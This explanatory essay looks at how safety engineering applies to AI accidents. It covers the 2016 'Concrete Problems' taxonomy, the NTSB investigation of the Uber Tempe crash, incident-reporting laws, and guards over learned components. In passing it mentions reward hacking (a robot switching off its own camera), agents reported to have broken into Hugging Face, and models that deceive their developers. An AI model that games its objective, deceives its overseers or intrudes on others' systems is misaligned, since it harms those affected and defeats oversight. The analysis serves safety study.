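# Safety engineering applied to AI risk: what followed from treating AI failures as accidents

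## What it meant to call AI failures accidents

Safety engineers try to keep machines, and the organisations that run them, from killing people or causing other serious losses. They work on aircraft, chemical plants, nuclear reactors and much else. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that most of their tools are fifty to seventy years old. She has long argued that those tools rest on an incomplete picture of why accidents happen.

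AI safety is a younger field than safety engineering and developed largely apart from it. Many of its early worries were about future machines with badly chosen goals. From 2016, some of its researchers described one class of AI risk as "accidents", meaning harm that nobody intended. Engineers had already used the word for generations. Over the following ten years, accident investigators, academic engineers and eventually AI companies applied methods made for aircraft and reactors to systems that learn their behaviour from data. How well those methods work for AI depends partly on what each field meant by "accident".

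### The definition of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set the usage. It defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from badly designed AI systems in real-world use. It distinguished them from problems of privacy, security and fairness, and from deliberate misuse of AI to cause harm. Public discussion of unintended harm had dwelt on superintelligent machines, and the researchers wrote partly to change the tone of that debate. They thought the discussion would be more productive and less speculative if it focused on practical problems in current machine learning.

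Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where in the design process something went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example. First, the designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that is the quicker way across the room (a negative side effect), or switch off its own camera so that it finds no mess (reward hacking, which means meeting the objective as written but defeating its purpose). Second, the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask people about every object. They called this the problem of scalable oversight. Third, the objective may be sound, but the problem may come from how the robot learns. It may experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (a failure of safe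 exploration), or use harsh chemicals in an office because they worked on a factory floor (distributional shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the situations it later meets).

All five describe a gap between what a designer wanted and what the trained system did. The users, managers and regulators around the robot hardly appear in them.

Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that accidents of this kind arise in almost any engineering discipline. Their survey of neighbouring work opens with researchers on "cyber-physical systems", which are computers that act on the physical world. They praised that community for its formal verification of the American aircraft collision-avoidance system, which meant proving mathematically that the design has certain safety properties, but noted that such work had not focused much on modern machine learning, where formal verification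 is often not feasible. This is a fair point about proofs, but proofs are a small part of what safety engineers do. The survey does not cover hazard analysis, accident investigation or the study of organisations, and the paper's reference list has no entry for Leveson or for Charles Perrow, the sociologist whose work on accidents in complex systems most safety engineers would know.

Other people valued the word because it was persuasive. In 2017 a contributor to an online forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI proposed replacing the term "AI risk" with "AI accidents". The contributor argued that "AI risk" made newcomers think of science fiction and made sceptics feel that they had to accept the most extreme scenario or nothing. "AI accidents" covered a range of severity. The least severe examples were a self-driving car crash caused by faulty software, a racially biased algorithm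 in the justice system and the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. A more severe one was a housekeeping robot that cooks the cat when told to cook something for dinner, and the most severe was a superintelligent system with a badly designed objective. A sceptic could doubt the last of these and still support research on the others. The term also matched the way engineers already talked, since they spoke of preventing car accidents and bridge collapses rather than "car risk" or "bridge risk".

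One commenter warned that AI researchers already cared about accidents in the narrow sense, such as keeping self-driving cars safe, and would agree with the new phrase while thinking of something quite different from superintelligence. The movement would seem less strange, but only by confusing the issues. Another objection was that an accident sounds like a single event in which a system departs from its normal behavior, whereas the fear about advanced AI is that a system will do terrible harm by following its specification thoroughly.

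That seems right as a remark about everyday English. Among safety engineers, though, harm done by a machine that meets its specification is an ordinary kind of accident, and much of their vocabulary exists to describe it.

### What engineers mean by the word

A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for a system regard as unacceptable, such as a pedestrian's death or a wrecked car. Thomas (2013), in tutorial slides on hazard analysis, counts damage to property and the environment as losses, along with death and injury. An accident is the undesired or unplanned event that causes the loss.

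A hazard exists before any loss occurs. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction to the field for people who work on AI, Dobbe (2022) uses Leveson's definition of a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the worst conditions in its surroundings also occur. Driving at motorway speed ten metres behind a lorry is a hazard because it will lead to a crash if the lorry brakes. The driver can't control the lorry but can control the gap. Engineers target hazards because designers and operators can remove them without having to predict what everyone else will do.

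Component failure is a narrower term, meaning that a part has stopped doing what its specification requires. If a car's brake fluid leaks out and the pedal sinks to the floor, the brakes have failed. Reliability is the probability that a part will not fail over a stated time under stated conditions.

Reliable parts do not guarantee a safe machine, though people often assume they do. Leveson spends much of the second chapter of *Engineering a Safer World* explaining why, and brakes are one of her examples. Suppose a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes were reliable because they worked as designed, but no brakes of that design could have stopped the car in time. Brakes that broke down half as often would not have helped. A machine can also be unreliable but safe. A car that won't start on cold mornings is unreliable, but it endangers no one while it sits in the garage.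 Sometimes reliability and safety even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and may do more damage.

Leveson's clearest example of an accident in which no part failed is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, as expected. The programmers had been told to assume that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not thought through how the two would interact. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident and argues that such accidents become more common as designs grow too complex for anyone to foresee all the interactions.

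Something similar had happened on 7 May 2016, a month before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. A Tesla Model S under the control of Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's control system could not identify the crossing lorry and had not been designed to. By Leveson's definition the system did not fail, because it was not required to recognise the lorry. As Dobbe recounts, the NTSB also faulted a design that let the driver take his attention off the road for long stretches and use Autopilot in ways that Tesla's own guidance warned against. Dobbe draws two requirements from this. The makers must either ensure that the vision system detects foreseeable situations such as a crossing lorry or confine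 it to places where its errors cannot create a hazard, and something must keep the driver attentive.

Component failure is also harder to define for a vision system than for brakes, because a vision system is usually a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written specification. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that software safety engineering is not enough for AI because its methods rely on a control structure that people have programmed explicitly, whereas a neural network learns its control structure and stores it in weights that nobody can read.

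The "stated conditions" in the definition of reliability also cause trouble. Amodei and colleagues observed that most machine learning systems come with a very brittle implicit contract, under which they are sure to perform well only if the data in use has the same distribution as the training data. That is rare in practice and hard to check. A statistician can try to estimate performance in a new setting by weighting each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀(x) is how common an input x was in training and p*(x) is how common it is in use. This correction assumes that the right answer for a given input is the same in both settings, which nobody can test without some right answers from the new one. When the settings differ a lot, the variance of the estimate becomes very large or even infinite. The system may then fail silently, with high confidence in its wrong answer. A car maker can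 ask a supplier how the brakes behave on wet roads at a given speed and expect a reliable figure, but such a figure is much harder to get for a learned vision system on unfamiliar roads.

### Whether the word excuses anyone

The 2016 definition attributed accidents to poor design. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that this looks only at the last step before the harm. Policy analysts had come to divide AI risks into accidents and misuse, and so asked for more careful engineers or fewer malicious users. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third perspective, structure, meaning the incentives and competitive pressures that AI creates and that its developers work under. They argued that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if any one person had behaved differently, just as the steepness of a slope may explain an avalanche better than whatever set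 it off.

David Krueger, an AI researcher whom Amodei and colleagues had thanked for his comments on their paper, objected to the word "accident" itself. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argued that most of the risk of human extinction from AI is structural, "like climate change". He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly, as happens with any technology whose harms fall on other people unless regulators step in. Calling the result an accident, he wrote, absolves those responsible, because the word suggests something unpredictable when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He thought "misuse" was misleading too, because it suggests that someone intends harm. In his view, hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk to everybody in return for a large benefit to themselves.

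Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that "accident" implies blame when it is applied to a product. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner are called "accidents", and people blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" was the word that let people off, because it sounds as though no particular person or company did wrong. Others in the discussion noted that the presidential commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame, and that aircraft manufacturers take the risk of crashes very seriously even though every crash is called an accident. But one commenter noted that road-safety specialists have been giving up the word because it sounds like an excuse. Krueger conceded that Shah had a good point, but his main worry was still that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives to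 be less careful. He later added that he objected less to either word than to presenting the two as the only choices.

The 737 MAX crashes give some support to both Shah and Krueger. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI with older technological disasters, says that business pressure caused Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's success on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not learn about, and the fatal crashes that followed grounded the whole fleet for well over a year. People call these crashes accidents and hold Boeing responsible, as Shah said, but the causes look much more like the incentives Krueger described than a designer's mistake.

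In safety engineering, calling something an accident leaves open who was at fault and how far back the causes go, so commercial pressure can be a cause just as a leaking pipe can. The AI definition is narrower. It refers to what the designer intended, so harms that a company foresees and accepts fit it badly. Krueger made a similar point when he remarked that a known side effect is not an accident.

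Safety researchers have long had ways of including organisations in their analyses. STAMP, Leveson's model of accidents, treats an accident as inadequate control of a whole system, including its managers and regulators. STPA, the hazard analysis built on it, looks for commands that would create a hazard if given, withheld or mistimed. High-reliability theory came from researchers who studied organisations such as American air traffic control and the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers to learn how they run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) argued in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that this school confused reliability with safety, as many engineers do with machines.

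A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to use the system. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) similarly argued that programmers should produce direct evidence that their software is dependable, because good working practices support that claim only to the extent that they are effective.

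### How safety engineers came to AI

There is not much evidence that the word "accident" drew safety engineers to work on AI. The best place to look is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a short workshop paper that Dobbe was already citing as a work of 2020. It begins with the research communities that had started to work on AI safety: control theory and formal methods, computer security, safety assurance, and AI itself. Raji and Dobbe describe them all as responding to failures in the world, such as fatal crashes of autonomous vehicles. They list *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as one of the AI field's own contributions and don't suggest that it attracted the other communities. One of the formal methods papers they cite, by Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, came out in June 2016, the same month as *Concrete Problems*, which is too early for it to be a response.

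They then applied the 2016 vocabulary to real cases, using three of the five problems. They treated the Williston crash and the 2018 death of a woman struck by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, as problems of safe exploration. In their view, both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, so errors were to be expected and the important question was whether anything would catch them. Their example for scalable oversight was a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital had spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help in the clinic. When the project closed, no physician had trusted the system enough to use it on patients.

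Side effects caused the most difficulty. Some were harms that a company could clearly see, such as the exposure of customers' viewing records in a Netflix contest to improve its recommendations. The vocabulary of accidents assumes a well-meaning designer, so it is little help in describing such harms.

Raji and Dobbe concluded that investigators rarely attribute such failures to a technological malfunction. A few chosen cases cannot show how often that is true, and some only loosely match the problems they are meant to illustrate. A customer's Tesla on a Florida highway is not exploring the way a mopping robot does, and a white trailer against a bright sky looks more like distributional shift, one of the two problems they left out. But the cases show that a taxonomy of design errors can miss what an accident investigator would consider the main cause.

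The 2016 paper affected system safety by giving critics something specific to argue against, though this was not the effect the 2017 forum contributor had in mind. Dobbe, who works at Delft University of Technology, names the paper in the first of his lessons from Leveson as an example of work that concentrates on the mathematics of a model and leaves out how people use it. He replies that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and gives the example of software that predicts where crimes will occur. Engineers can adjust the model until its outputs pass a fairness test, but a police force that already over-patrols certain districts will still make more arrests there, and may then add those arrests to the model's training data.

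Most of the other routes that brought safety engineers to AI are older than the accident framing. In the 1980s, software faults in the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, led to several deaths and injuries, and Leveson co-wrote the best-known study of the case in 1993. System-safety engineers had worked on software that controls dangerous equipment for decades before anyone asked them about machine learning. Self-driving cars brought in accident investigators, who had to explain fatal crashes regardless of what AI researchers called them. In 2019, three years after the paper, Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported that people concerned with accident risk were looking to machine learning scientists and engineers for help, while those concerned with misuse were trying to learn from other fields such as biotechnology. If the word "accident" had been drawing in safety engineers from outside, one would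 expect some sign of them by then. However, none of these writers asked the engineers why they had come, and work on car safety may hold better evidence.

More recently, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) split up the category of accidents. It divides the risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It recommends standard safety engineering, such as testing, for mistakes, which the company expects to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment. The company's strategy concentrates on those two. A system that pursues aims its designers never wanted would have been called an accident in 2016, but the newer division classes it as misalignment, a problem mainly for AI researchers working on better oversight.

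Safety engineers have not accepted that share of the work. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review written for governments. It welcomes the review's new references to system-safety approaches but, as its title says, considers the field as a whole stuck in technical terms. Kroll and colleagues are harsher. They argue that benchmark scores, alignment training and resistance to odd inputs are all properties of one component and cannot establish that the system around it is safe. They complain that people in AI safety often treat AI as so novel that traditional ideas of safety will not work and must be reinvented. They also refuse to discuss existential risk from hypothetical future systems because they think it draws attention away from how risk arises in real ones.

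## The 2018 Tempe crash as an accident investigation

The NTSB, which has investigated transport accidents since 1967, examined the first death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving car much as it would any other crash. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo sport utility vehicle that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with a driving system still in development, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber gave the investigators the car's data, so they could reconstruct the last few seconds in tenths of a second.

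### The last six seconds

The driving system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a goal that came with the label. For example, the software assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary.

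The investigators took this sequence from the car's records:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
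| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds; car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the steering wheel |

Herzberg was walking across the road all this time. Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her crossing. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build a new track, the software predicted she would travel along the next lane with the traffic.

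The one-second delay was a feature that Uber called action suppression. If avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, the software waited a second before acting, so that it could check that the hazard was real and the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator to the delay. Uber told investigators it had worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as it was allowed to if that could still prevent a crash. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

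The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (about 63 km/h). It had been slowing down for a right turn at the next junction.

Removing the delay would not have been enough to save her. Uber limited the car's braking to 7 metres per second squared, and let it increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The car therefore needed about 1.4 seconds to reach that limit, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact when the software detected the emergency. The software had repeatedly lost track of her movement in the four seconds before that, and this mattered more than the delay.

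### Which parts failed

Investigators found no component failure in the car's hardware. They inspected its brakes, lights, suspension, wheels and tyres and found no defects that could have affected the crash, and the driving system had reported no sensor or system failures. The software's rules also worked as Uber's engineers had intended. Among other things, they discarded an object's past positions when its label changed, delayed emergency braking, and assigned no goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from crosswalks.

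Disabling the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking was also a design decision. Both could detect pedestrians, but they were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. In the simulations, the factory braking avoided her in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

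Volvo had a stake in that result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. When the brakes would have come on, the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the top of the system's stated range for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the same model on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had solved both technical problems and left Volvo's system on.

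The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. This was a mistake, but it is hard to call it a component failure because the investigators describe no specification that the software failed to meet, such as a required rate of recognising pedestrians at night from a given distance.

The investigators are also unclear about why the mistake happened. In one passage they write that the software never classified the victim as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalkers. In another they write that the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, as long as it kept labelling that person a pedestrian. The crosswalk rule therefore helps to explain the bad predictions, but not obviously the bad labels. The investigators could read a written rule and work out its effect. But labelling objects is typically the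 job of a learned component, and they could report the labels it gave without really being able to explain them.

The investigators could continue without knowing why the system had made its errors. Like Raji and Dobbe after them, they assumed that an unfinished system would make errors and asked what Uber had put in place to catch those errors.

Uber relied mostly on the operator, and she was the closest thing to a failed component. Her instructions were to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and not to use her phone. She streamed a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about one second before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds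 to react and prevent the crash.

The board gave the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It also cited decades of research showing that people are very poor at watching automation for faults and get worse as faults become rarer. It called this "automation complacency" and criticised Uber for doing too little about it.

Uber had made her job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two operators per car (Fortune, 2019). Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the video, although reviews had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018.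 It sacked nine and retrained the other nine.

Uber had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience in safety management. This may help explain why the software was not designed to expect jaywalkers, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators said they met jaywalkers routinely. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash, but that is far too little driving to show that such a system is safe.

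Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with an operator in the car, whereas California required an application and reviewed each one. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked companies to submit voluntary safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them. Sixteen companies had submitted one by the time of the investigation, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. The National Transportation Safety Board named Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. It recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them, and that Arizona require an application with a plan for managing inattentive operators.

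### What Macrae added

Carl Macrae, who studies organisational risk at the University of Nottingham, used the crash to build a general account of how such systems fail. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, analysed 48 public documents. Eighteen came from the federal investigation, seven from Uber and its reviewers, and 23 from the press. He labelled everything relevant in each document, then grouped and compared the labels until he had 24 patterns of failure in five categories:

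- Structural risks come from how the parts of a system depend on each other. The mislabelling led to a bad prediction, which led to late braking.
- Organisational risks come from supervision, expertise and regulation. Moving from two operators to one is an example.
- Technological risks come from what the equipment can and cannot do, such as the software's inability to use past positions after a change of label.
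- Epistemic risks come from gaps in what people know about the system. Uber met jaywalkers regularly but did not improve the software's handling of them.
- Cultural risks come from shared values and assumptions, such as the belief that a person can watch a machine reliably for hours.

The categories overlap, as Macrae acknowledges. The one-second delay appears in three of them, as a structural feature that let a small problem grow, as an organisational failure to inform the operator, and as a technological choice to smooth the ride. The categories are therefore more useful as a checklist for investigators than as a way to count causes.

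Macrae's main addition to the official findings is a possible explanation for Uber's decisions. The NTSB recorded Uber's concern about false alarms. Macrae drew on press reports that Uber wanted to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018, and that in November 2017 it set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. According to one report, the company removed the car's emergency braking a few days later. Staff reportedly feared that a new chief executive would close the unit, and managers wanted to impress him on a test drive. The press also linked the switch to a single operator with a push to drive more miles. The industry and newspapers followed mileage closely, although it revealed little about the quality of the software.

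Other reports concerned how Uber learned from its own tests. One test car drove on the pavement and another nearly caused a collision, but nobody reviewed these events for several days, until an experienced manager pursued them. He thought Uber had too few people to study the results from all the cars it was running. A few days before Herzberg died, he recommended sharing details of such incidents more widely inside the company. Operators and other staff had no authority to stop the testing if they thought it unsafe.

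This evidence is weaker than the car's data. Two reporters wrote almost half of the press articles, partly from unnamed sources, and most of the material on Uber's culture comes from them. The braking change followed a comfort target, which suggests a motive but doesn't prove one. Macrae calls his framework provisional, and it rests on a single crash. Many companies that never killed anyone may have had ambitious deadlines and nervous managers, so we can't judge from one crash how much these things matter.

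The reports also do not fit easily with the board's explanation of the operator's behaviour. According to one, humans had to intervene every one to three miles across the fleet in the weeks before the crash. People are thought to stop paying attention when automation rarely fails, but this automation was apparently failing often. The operator had last taken over 19 minutes before the crash, so perhaps her own trip had been unusually smooth, but boredom or a television show might explain her inattention equally well.

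Reanalyses like Macrae's depend mainly on the official report and so inherit its omissions, as the systems engineer Appicharla points out in a study of the same crash, *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (2024). They also suffer from hindsight bias, because an analyst who knows the outcome will overestimate how much people could have foreseen, and from outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result. Hindsight is less of a problem than usual in this case, because the training with dummies and the 18 phone violations came before the crash, so Uber already knew about jaywalkers and distracted operators. It is harder to be sure that its managers should have seen how the software's rules would combine.

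### What investigators need

The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's records showed no activity, and police obtained streaming records that covered the whole journey. Investigators also visited the road at night and found that visibility was much better than it appeared in the car's video. In the video, Herzberg appears out of the dark about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. In a police test on the road, an officer could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet (about 194 metres) away.

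Some evidence did not exist. Volvo's safety system was off, so it had not recorded what it would have done. Uber had not tested the operator for drugs after the crash, as its policy required, and it could not document how often managers had checked the videos of operators.

Investigators also need access to people and companies. Congress gave the NTSB its mandate, and Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were formal parties to the investigation. This gave the agency technical help it would have struggled to find elsewhere, but it also meant relying on companies with a lot at stake. For example, the claim that Uber's newer software would have braked more than four seconds before the impact was based on Uber's own simulation. The agency cannot order anyone to act on its findings. The NTSB (2019) sent its recommendations to NHTSA that December and said it would appreciate a response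 within 90 days.

People are more likely to cooperate with an investigation that isn't meant to punish them. The agency's rules say that it does not assign fault or blame, and by law its accident reports can't be used in civil suits for damages. These protections did not prevent Arizona prosecutors from charging the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The agency's statement of probable cause also begins with her "failure", which sounds a lot like blame to most readers.

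Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, went further in a separate statement. He wrote that the crash "was not an accident", because accidents are unforeseeable and everything about this crash except its time and place was predictable. Krueger made much the same objection to the word four years later. Although the board avoids legal findings of fault, Landsberg also criticised the operator, Herzberg, Uber and NHTSA.

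### Investigating AI outside transport

In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* (September 2026), Hassan Shahidi, the head of the Flight Safety Foundation, said that international rules similarly direct air investigators to find out what happened and prevent it from happening again, not to assign liability. He thought this "learning culture" was particularly relevant to AI. Alan Tan, a professor of aviation law, said in the same article that everyone agrees aircraft need to be safe, but there is little agreement on how far to prioritise safety in AI.

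Someone investigating a chatbot or coding agent failure would want much the same evidence as in Tempe: a record of what the system received and did, the exact version of the model, and the means to run it again. The developer usually holds all of these. The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for AI in general. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and the main published accounts came from OpenAI and two research organisations.

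The best-known public record of AI failures is the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group the reports into incidents. The Tempe crash is one of its earliest entries. The database is useful for finding out that a kind of failure has happened before, but most of its material comes from news articles, so it misses failures journalists don't hear about. It also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times the systems were used without incident. Its editors have no power to obtain a company's records, which investigators in Tempe used to correct both a witness's account and the impression given by a video.

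Some AI developers now have a legal duty to report incidents. In the European Union, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. Neither duty would cover a driving system like Uber's, which is not a general-purpose model. American car makers and operators instead report certain crashes to NHTSA under an order first issued in 2021.

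Reporting an incident is also much less than investigating it. The California law requires developers to tell a state office when something has gone wrong, but it does not set up a team of independent investigators to find out why. Both laws mainly concern harm that has already happened. In California, a developer that loses control of a model must report it as a loss of control only if someone is injured or killed, although a separate category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. An AI incident that injured no one, like Uber's test car driving along the pavement, would therefore probably go unreported.

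## Bloomfield and Rushby on whether a learned component can be trusted

Accident investigators work backwards from a loss. Before a system enters service, assurance engineers try to justify the claim that it will cause serious harm very rarely or never. The investigators in Tempe could finish their report without explaining why Uber's software had mislabelled Elaine Herzberg, but an engineer deciding whether to allow that software on the road would have needed the explanation much more.

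Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025) that nobody can yet justify strong claims about a learned component, so designers should make safety depend on it as little as possible. Bloomfield works at City St George's, University of London, and Rushby at SRI International, a research institute in California.

Bloomfield and Rushby start with how engineers approve the computers in aircraft and nuclear plants. Testing alone cannot demonstrate failure rates as low as these systems require, so engineers also examine how the system works. They identify the hazards and write requirements that remove or reduce them. Then they show that the specification meets the requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that anything else in the program, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no harm.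 This requires a nearly complete understanding of each critical component, including what it does, how and why it does it, and the surroundings it works in.

A learned component does not allow that understanding. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the component gives good answers on its training examples. Its developers hope it will also do well on similar inputs, but they have no strong way to guarantee this. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a review by an American expert committee, adds that the training data serve as the component's specification. That specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and lidar reading.

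This problem remains even if the AI works well. A detector might miss only one pedestrian in a billion, but nobody would be able to know that. Better training may lower the failure rate without giving anyone a way to prove how low it is.

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast their approach with attempts to make the learned component itself trustworthy through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. Some engineers have completed a safety case for a learned pedestrian detector. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome such work and accept that most real designs will combine the two approaches, but they think full assurance of learned behaviour is unachievable in most current applications.

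Governments license human drivers after a short test, even though nobody has a nearly complete understanding of them either. But Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so statisticians know how often human drivers kill people. A new driving system has no such record. Every car in a fleet may also run the same software and make the same mistake, while people's mistakes vary.

It is also unclear who must understand the system and how anyone would check that they do. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) proposes that developers, assessors and decision-makers each write down what they understand about a system, so that others can challenge it. He notes that people often believe they understand a mechanism until someone asks them to explain it step by step. He borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea that an account can rest on simplifications that are "true enough" for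 its purpose. This standard seems less demanding than nearly complete understanding, and it might allow more use of learned components. Bloomfield describes the method as work in progress, and the written statements could end up adding only paperwork.

### What a guard can and cannot do

If engineers can't establish that a learned component is safe, they can add a simpler component, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard, to check its behaviour and override it when necessary. Their clearest example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. Learned software flies the drone, while a conventional navigation system checks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone is about to leave the block. As long as the guard works, the drone stays inside whatever the learned software does. The guard is the only part that engineers have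 to understand nearly completely, and it is small enough for them to do so.

This is possible because a drone can measure its position without machine learning. A car has to recognise pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning. A conventional guard can check whether a planned path would hit anything in the car's model of its surroundings. But if learned software built that model and missed a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that would hit her. In Tempe, a guard that relied on the software's predictions of Herzberg's path would probably not have detected a problem until about 1.5 seconds before the impact.

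The guard could instead have its own cruder sensors, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking. The Volvo braking system that Uber had switched off was roughly this kind of guard, although some such systems use learned perception themselves. Emergency braking covers only some of the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that used 37 categories to classify 5.9 million crashes, and tests in which the automatic brakes on current cars helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but did nothing about collisions from the side at junctions. A collision guard also doesn't help when a driverless taxi gets in the way of an ambulance or fire crew, which San Francisco has reported dozens of times.

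A guard that brakes too readily causes problems of its own, as Uber feared when it introduced its one-second delay. The designer has to choose between a crude guard that engineers can vouch for and a more perceptive one that has the same weakness as the component it checks.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using both, as nuclear plants do. A reactor has a control system for normal running, a limitation system that steps in when conditions drift, and a shutdown system that engineers assure to a very high standard. The equivalent in a car would be a learned driving system, a second learned system dedicated to safety, and a conventional emergency brake. Suppose the driving system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect an unidentified obstruction at the last moment and stop the car violently. The second learned system could have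 changed lanes earlier as a precaution. Nobody needs to prove that this second system always works, because the emergency brake backs it up. It only has to make violent stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

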